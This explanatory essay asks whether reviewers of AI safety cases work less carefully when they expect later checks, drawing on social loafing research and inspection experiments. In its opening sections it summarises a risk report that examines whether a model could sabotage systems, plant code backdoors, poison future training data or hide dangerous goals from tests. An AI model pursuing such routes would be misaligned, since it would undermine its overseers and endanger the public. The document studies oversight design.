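# How to test whether reviewers work less carefully when they expect later checks

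## Staged review of AI models and the question to be tested

In a staged review, several people or teams examine the same evidence one after another before anyone acts on it. AI developers have begun to work this way. Before a company releases a new model, staff who took no part in writing its safety argument may check that argument, an outside organisation may check it again, and a committee of the board may look over the result. The reasoning is that a second reader will catch some of what the first missed.

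That reasoning assumes that the first reader works as hard as they would have alone. But a person who knows that somebody else will go through the same pages later may skim them. Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. Expecting a later check could also make the first reader more careful, since a careful second reader will expose any carelessness. The question to be tested is whether a reviewer who expects others to follow misses more than one who believes their own review is the last.

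### What the reviewers of Claude Opus 4.6 had to check

Reviewers receive the release package: the evaluations, the transcripts of the model's behaviour, the safety argument and the supporting evidence. A good part of one such package is public. In early 2026 Anthropic wrote a *Sabotage Risk Report* on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, meaning use its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The report came out shortly after the model's launch, so its reviewers were checking a model already in public use, but they did the same work that a review before release requires.

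Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible", based on four claims. First, models trained under its current practices are unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently. Second, the company's tests of Opus 4.6, which included simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings and monitoring of pilot use, found no evidence of such goals. Third, the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests. Fourth, its capacity for concealed reasoning and for long, complex plans is too limited for it to do ambitious harm under the existing safeguards. The company also argued that each of eight routes to catastrophe, such as planting backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of future models, adds little risk.

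A reviewer has to decide whether the evidence supports a report's conclusions, and much of that work is close reading. Anthropic's case that the model could not yet do a junior researcher's job rested mainly on a poll of its own staff. The report said that 0 of 16 respondents believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared that figure with the system card, the longer document that Anthropic publishes alongside a model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that three respondents had at first called the replacement likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after a follow-up, which METR thought might have put pressure on them. Finding the discrepancy took no rare skill, since it was visible to anyone who compared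 the two documents.

Reviewers can resolve other gaps only by asking the developer. To check that training did not reward power-seeking, Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, score each of its training environments (the tasks on which a model practises) from 0 to 100 for that danger. None scored above 18, but a footnote excluded a "small minority" of environments on which the scoring had failed. Anthropic told METR that these made up 4% of the environments and that staff had given them a basic check by hand, which removed much of the worry.

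### Who saw whose findings

Two teams reviewed the report. The first was Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which had access to the passages the company cut from the public version. Anthropic wrote in the introduction that some external reviewers would also get those passages, so any internal reviewer who read the introduction knew to expect an outside review.

METR, the outside reviewer, received an unredacted draft of the report on February 11, 2026, asked for clarification on more than two dozen points, and sent Anthropic its first review on February 25. Anthropic sent a revised report on March 3, and METR updated its review to match. Anthropic also gave METR a draft of the internal team's review during this process. METR does not say when it read that draft, and the timing matters because reading a colleague's conclusions early could affect the rest of a reviewer's work.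 In a 2025 pilot, METR also had the internal team's unredacted draft while it worked. Anthropic published both reviews from the pilot, and the staff who had written the report largely agreed with them but did not endorse every concern.

This was therefore a non-blinded sequence: the second reviewer saw the first reviewer's findings. In a blinded sequence the second reviewer works without them.

The outside review clearly had an effect. METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones after Anthropic's revisions. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had traced dangerous goals mainly to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, when they might also arise earlier. METR's rating of the claim about training practices rose from "mostly agree" in its review of the February version to "agree" in its March review. METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion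 both times, but said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use without a major incident.

We can't tell from any of this how hard the internal team worked. To find out, we would need to compare its review with one the same team did of the same report while believing that nobody would review it afterward, and no such comparison exists.

### What companies must do now

Arrangements like this one are spreading. On December 3, 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) met the US administration's AI task force. By December 31, each is to have set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hired an external auditor, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and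 will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how a model moves from research to use by staff and then to public release. Before each move, the model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards, according to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). An internal advisory group may examine the decisions, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, and outside parties test the most capable models before release. OpenAI would also like reviewers to have a full safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those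 used in aviation, but *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls this an aspiration.

Internal reviewers at the six companies will soon have good reason to expect that someone else will review the models after them. The terms Reuters reported leave open whether the auditor will read the internal team's findings first.

### Scoring a review

A later check is any review stage that comes after a reviewer's own and could catch what that reviewer missed. The Stress-Testing Team was the first-position reviewer, meaning the first to work in the sequence, and METR's review was a later check on its work. METR's review had no later check, unless the public counts as one.

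Diligence is the effort a reviewer puts into looking for flaws. It is separate from skill, since an expert can be lazy and a novice thorough. It is also separate from willingness to report flaws. For example, a reviewer might look hard enough to notice the odd result in the staff poll, but judge it too small to mention and leave it for the next team.

Real reviews don't measure diligence, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. METR's list of issues includes only the ones it noticed, and it had reason to suspect that more remained. Anthropic told METR privately that one set of experiments, on whether the model could carry out hidden side tasks, had methodological problems. METR said this slightly raised its expectation of uncaught problems in other experiments.

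Experimenters can get around the difficulty by planting known errors, called seeded flaws, in the review material. In a package like Anthropic's, a seeded flaw might be a poll result that disagrees with an appendix, or a missing footnote about the environments that went unscored. The catch rate is the share of seeded flaws that a reviewer, or a sequence of reviewers, reports. Experimenters also have to count false alarms, which are reports of a flaw where there is none, because a reviewer who objected to every paragraph would catch every seeded flaw.

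### How much a slip costs

Take two reviewers who each catch 70% of the flaws, and suppose that they are independent, meaning that a flaw the first one missed is no harder for the second to catch than any other. (The 70% is an assumption for easy arithmetic, and no measurement of AI reviewers lies behind it.) The first misses 30%. The second misses 30% of those, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so 9% of the flaws escape both and the pair catches 91%. In general, if the two catch rates are p₁ and p₂, the pair catches

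1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Suppose the first reviewer relaxes because a second is coming, and catches only 50% of flaws, while the second still catches 70%. The share that both miss is then 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The pair's catch rate falls only from 91% to 85%, but the share of flaws that reach the public rises from 9% to 15%, an increase of two thirds.

The pair still does better than one reviewer at 70%. If only the first reviewer becomes less careful, the pair can never do worse than a single reviewer, because even if the first catches nothing, the second still catches as much as it would alone.

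Things are different if both slip. The second reviewer may have no later check to lean on, but can lean on the earlier one, or on a third stage such as a board committee. Suppose that each now catches a share q. The pair catches 1 − (1 − q)², and it does no better than a lone reviewer at 70% when

(1 − q)² = 0.3, so q = 1 − √0.3 ≈ 0.45.

If each reviewer catches only about 45%, the two together catch about as much as a single reviewer who believes nobody else will check. Below 45%, the company would do better with that single reviewer.

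The same calculation works for any starting catch rate. A lone reviewer who catches 50% does as well as a pair who each catch 29%, and one who catches 90% does as well as a pair who each catch 68%. A drop of 21 points in the first case, or 22 in the second, therefore cancels the benefit of adding a second reviewer. The drop needed is never more than 25 points, whatever the starting rate. That is a large drop, but it could happen when a reviewer is tired, has a deadline and knows a colleague will check the work next.

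Adding a third review stage helps less if it makes the first two reviewers less careful. Three independent reviewers who each catch 70% of flaws let 2.7% through. If the first two catch only 50% and the third still catches 70%, 7.5% get through, nearly three times as many.

### Two other reasons why a second review can add little

This arithmetic assumes that reviewers are independent, which they rarely are. A second review may therefore catch fewer problems than predicted even when every reviewer has worked as hard as they could.

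One cause is a shared blind spot. Reviewers with similar training who read the same documents tend to miss the same things, and none of them can see a flaw that leaves no trace in what the developer supplied. Suppose that neither of two reviewers can see 20% of the flaws, and that each catches 87.5% of the rest. Each catches 70% overall. Together they catch about 79%, well short of the 91% they would catch if their misses were independent, and more effort on the visible flaws could not raise that above 80%. METR had a similar worry about automated review. It advised Anthropic to use several different language models for important jobs such as scanning training environments, partly so that an issue one system misses does not go unseen.

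The other cause is copying. A second reviewer who has read the first reviewer's findings may adopt those verdicts, and may assume that anything the first reviewer didn't mention is sound. If the second reviewer adopts the first's verdict on half of the flaws and checks the other half independently, the second reviewer's own catch rate is still 70%, but the pair now catches only 80.5%. Copying was possible in the Opus 4.6 sequence because METR read the internal draft. METR's long list of objections makes wholesale copying hard to believe, but the draft could still have influenced where METR chose to look, and the published review would not show that.

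In both of these examples, each reviewer keeps an individual catch rate of 70%, and the harm comes from overlap in what the two reviewers miss. Reduced diligence, by contrast, lowers an individual reviewer's catch rate. An experimenter can therefore distinguish reduced diligence from overlap by measuring first-position reviewers on their own. These reviewers have no earlier findings to copy, and if they are randomly assigned to expect a later check or not, blind spots should be about equally common in both groups.

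In the basic experiment, every reviewer gets the same release package with the same seeded flaws. The experimenter tells a randomly chosen half that another team will review the package after them, and tells the rest that theirs is the last review. The experimenter then compares the two groups' catch rates and false alarms. If the reviewers who expect a later check catch fewer flaws, by more than chance would explain, then the expectation caused the difference.

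## Why a later check could lower or raise effort

Psychologists have studied shared work for about a century, mostly with tasks much simpler than reading a safety argument. Their theories give good reasons to expect a reviewer to make less effort when somebody else will check the work, and some good reasons to expect more effort.

### Social loafing

When the engineer Max Ringelmann had workers pull on a rope, eight of them together pulled less than four times as hard as one worker alone. They may have tried less hard, or they may only have pulled at slightly different moments and in slightly different directions. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, separated the two explanations with a shouting task. Groups of six students wore blindfolds and headphones, and a loud recording of other people shouting kept them from hearing one another or themselves. On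 some trials, the experimenters led a student to believe that one other person or the whole group was shouting too, when that student was shouting alone. Poor coordination could not affect the volume on these trials, so any drop had to come from reduced effort. Students reached 82% of their solo intensity when they believed one other person was shouting, and 74% when they believed five others were.

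The basic experiment on reviewers has the same design.

One explanation that Latané and colleagues offered concerns credit and blame. If a group of n people splits the reward for its total output equally because nobody can tell who did what, each person gets back 1/n of what their extra effort adds. Their incentive to work is therefore 1/n of what it would be alone. If the shouters' effort had fallen in proportion to this incentive, they would have shouted at half strength in a pair and at one-sixth strength in a group of six, but they slackened much less than that.

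Another explanation is that people try to do enough rather than as much as possible, and need to do less themselves when others help. Latané and colleagues doubted this explanation for shouting, because they kept reminding the students to be as loud as they could. It is more plausible for reviewers, who can't know how many flaws there are and may feel that a dozen good comments are enough.

Shouting is very different from checking a release package. In the closest early experiment that Latané and colleagues cite, people judged poems and editorials. Those in a group of unidentifiable judges reported less mental effort than those with sole responsibility.

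### Effort that seems dispensable

Release reviewers are usually identifiable, since a review carries the name of a team or an organisation. But people may still try less hard when their work can be identified. Kerr and Bruun (1983), in *Dispensability of member effort and group motivation losses*, tested the idea that people reduce their effort when the group seems able to succeed without them.

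Kerr and Bruun compared different kinds of task. On a disjunctive task, the group does as well as its best member, as in a quiz where one right answer is enough. On a conjunctive task, it does only as well as its worst member, as when roped climbers move at the pace of the slowest. In the first experiment, with 189 students, weaker members held back when only the best score counted, and stronger members held back when only the worst did. Group size made no difference, which Kerr and Bruun attributed to a fault in their procedure. They corrected the fault in an experiment with 73 people, and effort on both kinds of task fell as groups grew, even though the experimenters could identify every member's performance.

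Catching flaws in sequence is a disjunctive task, because only one reviewer needs to catch a flaw to stop it. Under this theory, reviewers are most likely to slacken when they think the next reviewer is better than they are. A small internal team might well think that about a specialist outside evaluator, and signing its own review would not change that belief.

The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, raised a similar worry about nuclear security. Engineers often add spare parts to make a machine more reliable, but people, unlike parts, know when they have a backup. After the September 11 attacks, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities, and Sagan warned that this could make the facilities less secure. Every new guard is another person who might be working for the attackers. Managers who feel safer may take more risks.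 And guards who know that others are on duty may leave the watching to them, which Sagan called social shirking.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, turned Sagan's argument into a computer simulation. In the simulation, infiltration made security worse as the number of guards grew. Shirking wasted guards and aggravated the infiltration problem. This agrees with the arithmetic for two equally good reviewers, where one careless reader cannot make the pair worse than a single reviewer. But the simulation contains no data on real guards, so it can only show what follows from Sagan's assumptions.

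Sagan's critics made two points that also apply to reviewers. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, noted that the argument only shows that managers should think carefully about the number of guards. Sagan himself acknowledged that adding some could still bring a substantial benefit. Apostolakis, whose reply Ghaffarzadegan summarises, doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, because not every guard can do the required job. Some later checks on AI models may have the same weakness. A board committee that reads a summary of the safety argument is unlikely to notice that a staff poll disagrees with an appendix. If the technical reviewers relax because the committee comes after them, they are relying on a backup that can't do their job.

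### The collective effort model

Karau and Williams combined several of these ideas in *Social Loafing* (1993). Their collective effort model starts from the assumption that people work hard when they expect their effort to bring them something they value. In a group, that expectation depends on a chain of links:

1. More effort improves the person's own performance. A reviewer who reads more closely finds more flaws.
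2. The person's performance improves the group's performance. The extra catches raise the share of flaws that the whole sequence catches.
3. The group's performance affects the group's outcome. The developer fixes the flaws, or delays the release.
4. The group's outcome affects the person's own outcome, such as their reputation or their satisfaction with the job.
5. The person values that outcome.

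The strengths of the links multiply, so one weak link reduces motivation however strong the others are. A later check weakens the second link. Suppose the next stage catches 70% of flaws, whether or not the first reviewer found them. The next stage would then have caught seven of every ten flaws the first reviewer catches, so only three of those ten catches change what reaches the public.

In the model, people also have a reason to work well if others can judge their individual work, because good performance brings them praise and bad performance brings embarrassment, whatever happens to the group. A later check may therefore weaken one source of motivation and strengthen another.

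Karau and Williams also pooled 78 studies and found that people working collectively put in an average of 0.44 standard deviations less effort than people working alone, a moderate effect. If effort follows a bell curve, the average person in a group tries less hard than about two thirds of people working alone. The drop in effort was smaller when others could evaluate each person's work, when the task was meaningful, and when people expected their co-workers to do badly.

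A later meta-analysis, *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?* (Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier, 2021), found no such average loss, and no average gain either. It combined research on effort losses and effort gains, which had mostly developed separately, and covered 622 comparisons of effort in individual work and in teams, with a combined sample of 320,632. Effort depended on the design of the work, specifically on how dispensable a person's contribution was, how easily people could compare themselves with one another, and how easily others could evaluate them. The meaningfulness of the task did not have the effect that Torka and colleagues expected. It also made no difference whether the team had been formed only for the occasion, which suggests that experiments on this question can use strangers.

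A later check makes the first reviewer more dispensable, which should lower effort, but it may also make the first reviewer's work easier to judge, which should raise effort. An average of zero could therefore come from two opposing effects that cancel out. To predict the result for AI release review, we would have to know which effect is larger there, and we can't learn that from a meta-analysis of other tasks.

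Torka and colleagues found something else that matters for an experiment on reviewers. People who had worked harder in a team reported working harder, but people who had slackened did not report slackening. It would therefore be a mistake to simply ask reviewers whether a later check made them relax. (The judges of poems and editorials, who did report less effort, seem to have been unusual.)

Position in the sequence could also matter. In *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues (2017) reanalysed 302,576 swims from individual and relay races. The first swimmers in a relay put in less effort than in individual races, and later swimmers put in more. This held only when the team could realistically expect a result that the swimmers valued as much as individual success. Otherwise, swimmers in every position put in less effort. In a second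 study, with 228 people, they found that the pattern came from the order itself, not the relative strength of the team members.

A natural explanation is that teammates can make up for a slow first leg but not a slow last one. An internal review team that works before an outside auditor is in the first swimmer's position. The comparison is loose, though, because the second swimmer doesn't check the first one's swim for mistakes.

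### Why a reviewer might try harder

A reviewer's misses normally go unnoticed unless a careful second reader finds them, unlike a relay swimmer's time, which appears on the scoreboard whatever the teammates do.

Evaluation potential is psychologists' term for how well others can identify and judge a person's own contribution. People should loaf less when it is higher. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* provides some support for this among people who share a checking task, as their loafing disappeared when they expected feedback on their individual performance.

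Whether a later check raises evaluation potential depends on who sees the first reviewer's findings. In a non-blinded sequence, the second reviewer can see what the first one missed. For this reason, as Cymek explains in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024), researchers expected first inspectors to loaf only when their partner would never see their decisions. But even in a blinded sequence, a manager could compare the two sets of findings afterward, and a first reviewer who knew that would have good reason to be careful.

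Social compensation is the extra effort people make because they expect a partner to perform badly. A first-position reviewer might expect little from an auditor whom the company hired in a hurry and who has never worked on such a model. If the reviewer cares whether the release is safe, they may try to catch everything themselves.

Kerr (1983), in *Motivation Losses in Small Groups*, found that people cut their own effort when a capable partner was free-riding, which he called the sucker effect. A reviewer might therefore work harder to cover for a later team that lacks the skill, but not for a capable one that doesn't try.

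Opposing effects can also cancel out, which makes a result of "no difference" hard to interpret. *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) found that inspectors tried equally hard whether or not they expected a second inspection. Possible explanations included both loafing and compensation, as well as limitations of the method.

### A small model of the reviewer's stake

A short algebraic model shows when a later check should lower effort and when it should raise it. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any experiment.

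Suppose the reviewer misses a flaw. It costs the reviewer L if the flaw escapes every stage, and R if a later stage catches it. These are costs to the reviewer personally. L might consist of guilt and blame after an accident, while R might be the embarrassment of having a colleague find what the reviewer overlooked. If a later stage catches the flaw with probability q, the reviewer's stake in it, meaning the expected cost of a miss, is

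(1 − q)L + qR.

With no later check, q is 0 and the stake is L. A later check changes the stake by q(R − L), so it lowers effort only if R is below L, and raises effort if R is above L.

To get from stakes to catch rates, we need to say what effort achieves. Suppose that a reviewer who puts in effort e catches the flaw with probability 1 − exp(−e), so that the first hours of reading help most and later hours help less. Each unit of effort costs the reviewer 30 in time and tedium. If S is the stake, the reviewer's total expected cost is

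S exp(−e) + 30e.

This is lowest when S exp(−e) = 30, where a little more effort would save exactly as much as it costs. Since exp(−e) is the chance of missing the flaw, the catch rate that is best for the reviewer is 1 − 30/S. If S is 30 or less, the reviewer does best by not looking at all.

If L is 100 and there is no later check, the best catch rate is 1 − 30/100, or 70%. If a later stage catches 70% of flaws and R is 20, the stake falls to 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44, and the best catch rate falls to about 32%. If R is 150 instead, the stake rises to 135 and the best catch rate rises to about 78%.

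If the two stages are independent and the first reviewer's effort doesn't change, together they would catch 91% of flaws. When R is 20, they catch only about 80%, so the share they miss more than doubles, from 9% to 20%. When R is 150, they catch about 93%.

The quality of the later check matters too, as these best catch rates for the first reviewer show:

| Cost to the reviewer if a later stage catches the miss (R) | Later stage catches 30% | Later stage catches 70% | Later stage catches 90% |
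|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61% | 32% | 0% |
| 100 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 150 | 74% | 78% | 79% |

A better second reviewer is more likely to catch the first reviewer's misses, which makes the first reviewer more careful when R is high. When R is low, the first reviewer becomes less careful instead.

R could be above L even though an escaped flaw does more harm to the world, because the reviewer may never face consequences for that harm. The flaw might stay hidden for years, and if it did cause an accident, people might blame the developer and forget who reviewed the model. A flaw that the next team finds within weeks is much easier to trace to the reviewer. METR published its objections to the Opus 4.6 report, so a serious problem that the internal team had overlooked could have ended up in print. If a colleague quietly corrects the mistake instead, R may be close to zero.

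The model leaves out professional pride. Many reviewers would hate to miss a flaw whether or not anyone else caught it. If this adds 100 to the reviewer's loss from every miss, the best catch rate is 85% with no later check and 79% with one when R is 20. The later check still lowers effort, but the catch rate falls by 6 percentage points instead of 38.

The reviewer also has to guess q, and may guess wrong. Suppose R is 20 and the reviewer, who takes no pride in the work, believes the next stage catches 90% of flaws when it actually catches 30%. The reviewer then does no work, and the whole sequence catches 30% of flaws instead of the 70% the reviewer would have caught alone. The sequence can do worse than the first reviewer alone only because the second reviewer is weaker.

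The model also cannot fully represent social compensation, in which people sometimes work harder than they would alone to make up for a weak partner. When R is below L, a weaker later check raises the stake toward L but never above it, so the reviewer in the model never works harder than they would alone. The model may also exaggerate how closely people follow their incentives, as the 1/n rule did for the shouters.

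False alarms are also missing. A reviewer who fears that the next team will expose a miss might report every doubtful point, and so catch more seeded flaws without looking any harder.

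## Laboratory experiments on people who share a checking task

Few experimenters have told people that someone would repeat their check and then measured how carefully they worked. Most studies of shared checking have two people do the task at the same time, or examine only the second person in a sequence. The experiments on first checkers are the most relevant to release reviewers, so this section focuses on them. Most of them found no loafing, and in one the first checkers seem to have tried harder than people who worked alone.

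### Checking a transcript with a backup

Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, asked students to check a transcript containing 12 planted errors. Some students worked alone. Others had a backup, which was another student, a faculty member, a computer, or a faculty member and a student together. The backup checked the transcript either before or after the student. The experimenters also varied whether anyone could tell whose work was whose. They counted the errors each student missed, the false alarms, and the errors the student noticed but put in the wrong category.

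In Bertović's summary of the results, students who worked alone made fewer mistakes than those with a backup. Students with a backup did better when their work was identifiable, and worse when they believed that the backup was highly reliable. Conte and Jacobs concluded that a backup can strengthen accountability or make it less clear, depending on the backup's status. They also found that accountability could make people more accurate and lead them to spend more time on the task.

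Reading a document for planted mistakes is closer to release review than the other tasks psychologists have used in this research. But the overall comparison between students with and without a backup doesn't isolate the students who went first. Cymek describes the loss as occurring among second reviewers, who spent less time on the document and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already reviewed it. This did not happen when the earlier reviewer was less reliable. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who follow a good reviewer than about people who expect a good reviewer to check their work later.

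Varying status is still a good idea, though later experiments on first checkers mostly dropped it. A student who expects a professor to read the transcript next may relax, because the professor will probably catch any remaining mistakes. But the student may also dread having the professor find a mistake. In the model of the reviewer's stake, a high-status next checker raises both q and R, which can have opposite effects on effort.

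### Looking for defects in a copper canister

Bertović ran the most direct test of the question, with people training to become professional inspectors. The task was a form of non-destructive testing, which means looking for defects in a component without damaging it. Participants viewed 20 ultrasound images on a computer, showing copper from canisters meant to hold spent nuclear fuel underground. They searched for "indications", patches of colour that stand out from the background and may be defects. Each image could contain zero to six indications, and there were 37 in total. Participants had to measure the size of each indication above a set brightness and enter it in a report.

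Thirty-two people took part, and 29 finished (23 trainees and 6 researchers). Each did the task twice. In one round, they read in the instructions that they were working alone. In the other, they read that a partner, with whom they could not communicate, would do the same task after them. Bertović balanced the order of the rounds so that practice would not favour either one, and shuffled the images. The cover story was that the study compared the efficiency of teams and individuals, judged by the quality of their results and the time they took.

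Expecting a later check made no significant difference. In both rounds, participants missed about one important indication on average and raised no false alarms. They misjudged the size of about five indications when they worked alone and about six when they expected a partner to follow.

Bertović had predicted loafing and offered several reasons why it did not occur. The trainees may have seen the task as a chance to learn something useful for their careers. They may also have cared about getting it right because nuclear waste is a serious subject. They took the test in groups of up to ten, so they may have assumed that their partner was a classmate, whom they would not want to let down.

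Other explanations concern the method. Participants inspected the same images twice in one session, so they may have kept working in the second round as they had in the first, regardless of the instructions. They may also have noticed that the two rounds were the same task. Bertović scored only the results of the inspection, so the experiment would not have detected less careful looking if participants still found everything.

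Participants were also anonymous in both rounds. Bertović chose this because of an earlier study in which experienced inspectors, afraid that their superiors would judge them, took hours over an area they would normally finish much faster. They returned to roughly their usual pace once the researchers promised anonymity. The choice was sensible, but because nobody could link results to a person, the experiment tested only whether people put in less effort when a later check makes them more dispensable. It did not test how a later check affects evaluation potential.

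### Searching simulated mammograms

The experiments by the psychologist Cymek recorded effort as well as results. They followed two studies that Cymek and Manzey published in 2022, in which people did three jobs at once in a simulated chemical plant. One job was to check the quality of chemicals. Participants did this alone, as the first of two checkers, or as the second.

First checkers did not reduce their effort in either version, although Cymek and Manzey had expected them to do so in the blinded version only. Second checkers reduced their effort a lot, but only in the non-blinded version. In both versions, the two checkers together examined more chemicals and found more defects than one person alone.

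Cymek then tested whether the results depended on doing three jobs at once by giving new participants only one. They searched simulated mammograms for the letter E, hidden in grey noise, while ignoring the letter F. The images were blurred except inside a small rectangle that participants moved with the mouse, so the program could record how much of each image they uncovered and how long they spent on it. Four images appeared at a time. After 24 seconds their frame turned yellow, and after another 12 it turned pink. Participants could search for as long as they liked but were asked to keep pink frames to a minimum.

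Targets were rare, as cancers are in real screening. Only 32 of the 320 images contained an E, with 36 targets in total and nine in each block of 80 images. People working alone found about 40% of the targets, which left plenty of room for the detection rate to rise or fall.

None of the participants had a real partner, but Cymek tried to convince those in the paired conditions that they did. They had to log in with their computer's address, and the program started only when both supposed partners had done so. First checkers saw the heading "first inspection" on their screens, and an icon flashed from time to time as if finished images were being sent to the partner. Second checkers had to wait about eight minutes for their first batch. Partitions kept participants from seeing one another, and a questionnaire before the start tested whether they had understood the instructions.

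In the first experiment, Cymek told paired participants that their partner would not see their marks and that only the pair's combined result would be evaluated. In theory, this is close to the worst case for effort, because each person's work duplicates the other's and nobody will judge it separately. Cymek predicted loafing in both positions. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (Ye, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in a mathematical model, where the final outcome is weak evidence of how hard the first person worked when later reviewers can repair a flawed report.

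In the second experiment, which was non-blinded, first checkers learned that the second person would see their marks. Cymek predicted that this would prevent loafing. Cymek excluded a few people who raised too many false alarms, which left 20 people working alone, 19 first checkers and 21 second checkers in the first experiment, and 19 people in each group in the second.

| | Alone | First checker | Second checker |
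|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: targets found, out of nine per block | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 |
| Blinded: share of image uncovered | 88.6% | 89.5% | 87.5% |
| Non-blinded: targets found, out of nine per block | 3.51 | 4.36 | 3.05 (last block only) |
| Non-blinded: share of image uncovered | 88.7% | 91.3% | 87.3% |
| Non-blinded: seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 |
| Non-blinded: false alarms per person | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 |

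First checkers showed no drop in effort on any of these measures. They found more targets than people working alone in both experiments, though neither difference was statistically significant. The clearest difference in effort was in the non-blinded experiment, where first checkers spent 17% longer searching each image than people working alone, but this also fell short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.072). Cymek suggests that people may work harder than they would alone when they know a partner will see their marks.

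Longer searches are evidence of diligence, but extra catches are harder to interpret because some may have come from a greater willingness to mark doubtful spots. First checkers in the non-blinded experiment raised more than twice as many false alarms as people working alone, although the difference was not significant and false alarms were rare in every group. People who expect a colleague to check their marks may mark more doubtful spots because a wrong mark is easy to remove, while a missing one is embarrassing.

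That explanation doesn't fit the blinded experiment. The two checkers together raised 3.00 false alarms, against 1.60 for a person working alone, so each raised about as many as a lone participant. Neither checker searched for longer, on average, since together they spent 15.3 seconds on an image, slightly less than twice the 7.95 seconds of a person working alone. Chance is a fairly good explanation for the extra catches, because they came with no measurable extra effort and no looser standard.

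Participants' own reports were of little help. In the blinded experiment, first checkers gave an average of 1.7 out of 7 to the statement that they had sometimes relied on their partner to get a short rest. People in all three groups said they had worked hard throughout, although everyone's search time fell over the session.

The second check increased the share of targets found. When Cymek paired the marks of first and second checkers, the pairs in the blinded experiment found 71% of the targets. Two people who each independently found 40% would together find 64%.

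### How much loafing the results can exclude

An experiment that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Cymek planned for about 50 participants in each experiment, which is enough to detect large differences between groups. With about 20 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. The average loafing effect in Karau and Williams's meta-analysis was about half that size, at 0.44. If the true effect were 0.44, an experiment like Cymek's would detect it only about 27% of the time, and two such experiments would both miss it more than half the time.

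The estimates of the difference in these experiments, with their margin of error, are more informative than the lack of significance. We could learn very little from the lack of significance alone.

Cymek's averages and test statistics imply that first checkers in the blinded experiment found an average of 0.9 more targets out of nine than people working alone, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.0 to 1.8. This is a gain of 10 percentage points in the catch rate, with an interval from no change to a gain of 20 points. In the non-blinded experiment, the gain was again about 0.9 targets, with an interval from −0.3 to 2.0, or from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 22.

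A loafing effect of 0.44 standard deviations would have been a loss of about 7 percentage points in the first experiment and 9 in the second. The intervals for first checkers exclude a loss of that size in both experiments. They also exclude the loss of 17 or 18 points that would make a second check pointless. By the arithmetic for two equally good reviewers, a pair does no better than one person who catches 40% if each of the two catches about 22%.

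When the two experiments are pooled, people who expected a later check scored about 10 points higher than people working alone, with an interval from 2 to 17. A single unlucky control group can't fully explain this gain, because each experiment had different people working alone and the two groups scored almost the same. But first checkers got different instructions in the two experiments, and Cymek had predicted a loss in one and no change in the other. Before relying on the gain, I would want someone to predict it in advance and find it again.

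Bertović's result is harder to interpret, because the published figures aren't enough to calculate a similar interval. Testing each person twice makes an experiment more sensitive, and 29 people are enough to detect an average change between rounds of a little over half the standard deviation of the individual changes. But the task was very easy. Participants missed one indication in 37, a detection rate of 97%, and people who normally find nearly everything can become much less careful before their detection rate noticeably drops.

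The model of effort from the previous section gives a rough idea of how many more flaws a reviewer would miss after cutting effort by a fifth. In that model, a catch rate of 97% corresponds to an effort e of about 3.6, and the cut raises the number of misses from one to about two out of 37 flaws. On a harder task, where the reviewer initially catches 70% of the 37 flaws, the same cut lowers the catch rate to 62% and adds three misses instead of one. Measuring the size of indications was harder than finding them, and participants made about one more sizing error when they expected a partner to follow, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

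Together, the experiments make it unlikely that merely knowing about a later check causes a large loss of effort in an hour or two of visual inspection. They are much less informative about other conditions. Cymek's participants knew nothing about their partner's ability, whereas an internal review team may know that a respected specialist organisation will check its work next. The participants had also volunteered for a short, paid session and had nothing else to do during it. They may have felt that the experimenter was watching, and Cymek expects that loafing could be greater in workplaces, where people feel less observed.

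### Two people monitoring at the same moment

Loafing occurs when two people share a checking task at the same time. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant. Participants used some mental arithmetic to order supplies, exchanged the fluid in a cooling system, and monitored an automatic system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, they had to open two readings and compare them with the system's report.

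One group did all three jobs alone. The other group did the first two alone but shared the monitoring with a person at the next desk. The experimenters told each pair that only the team's performance would count and that both would get credit for an error either of them caught.

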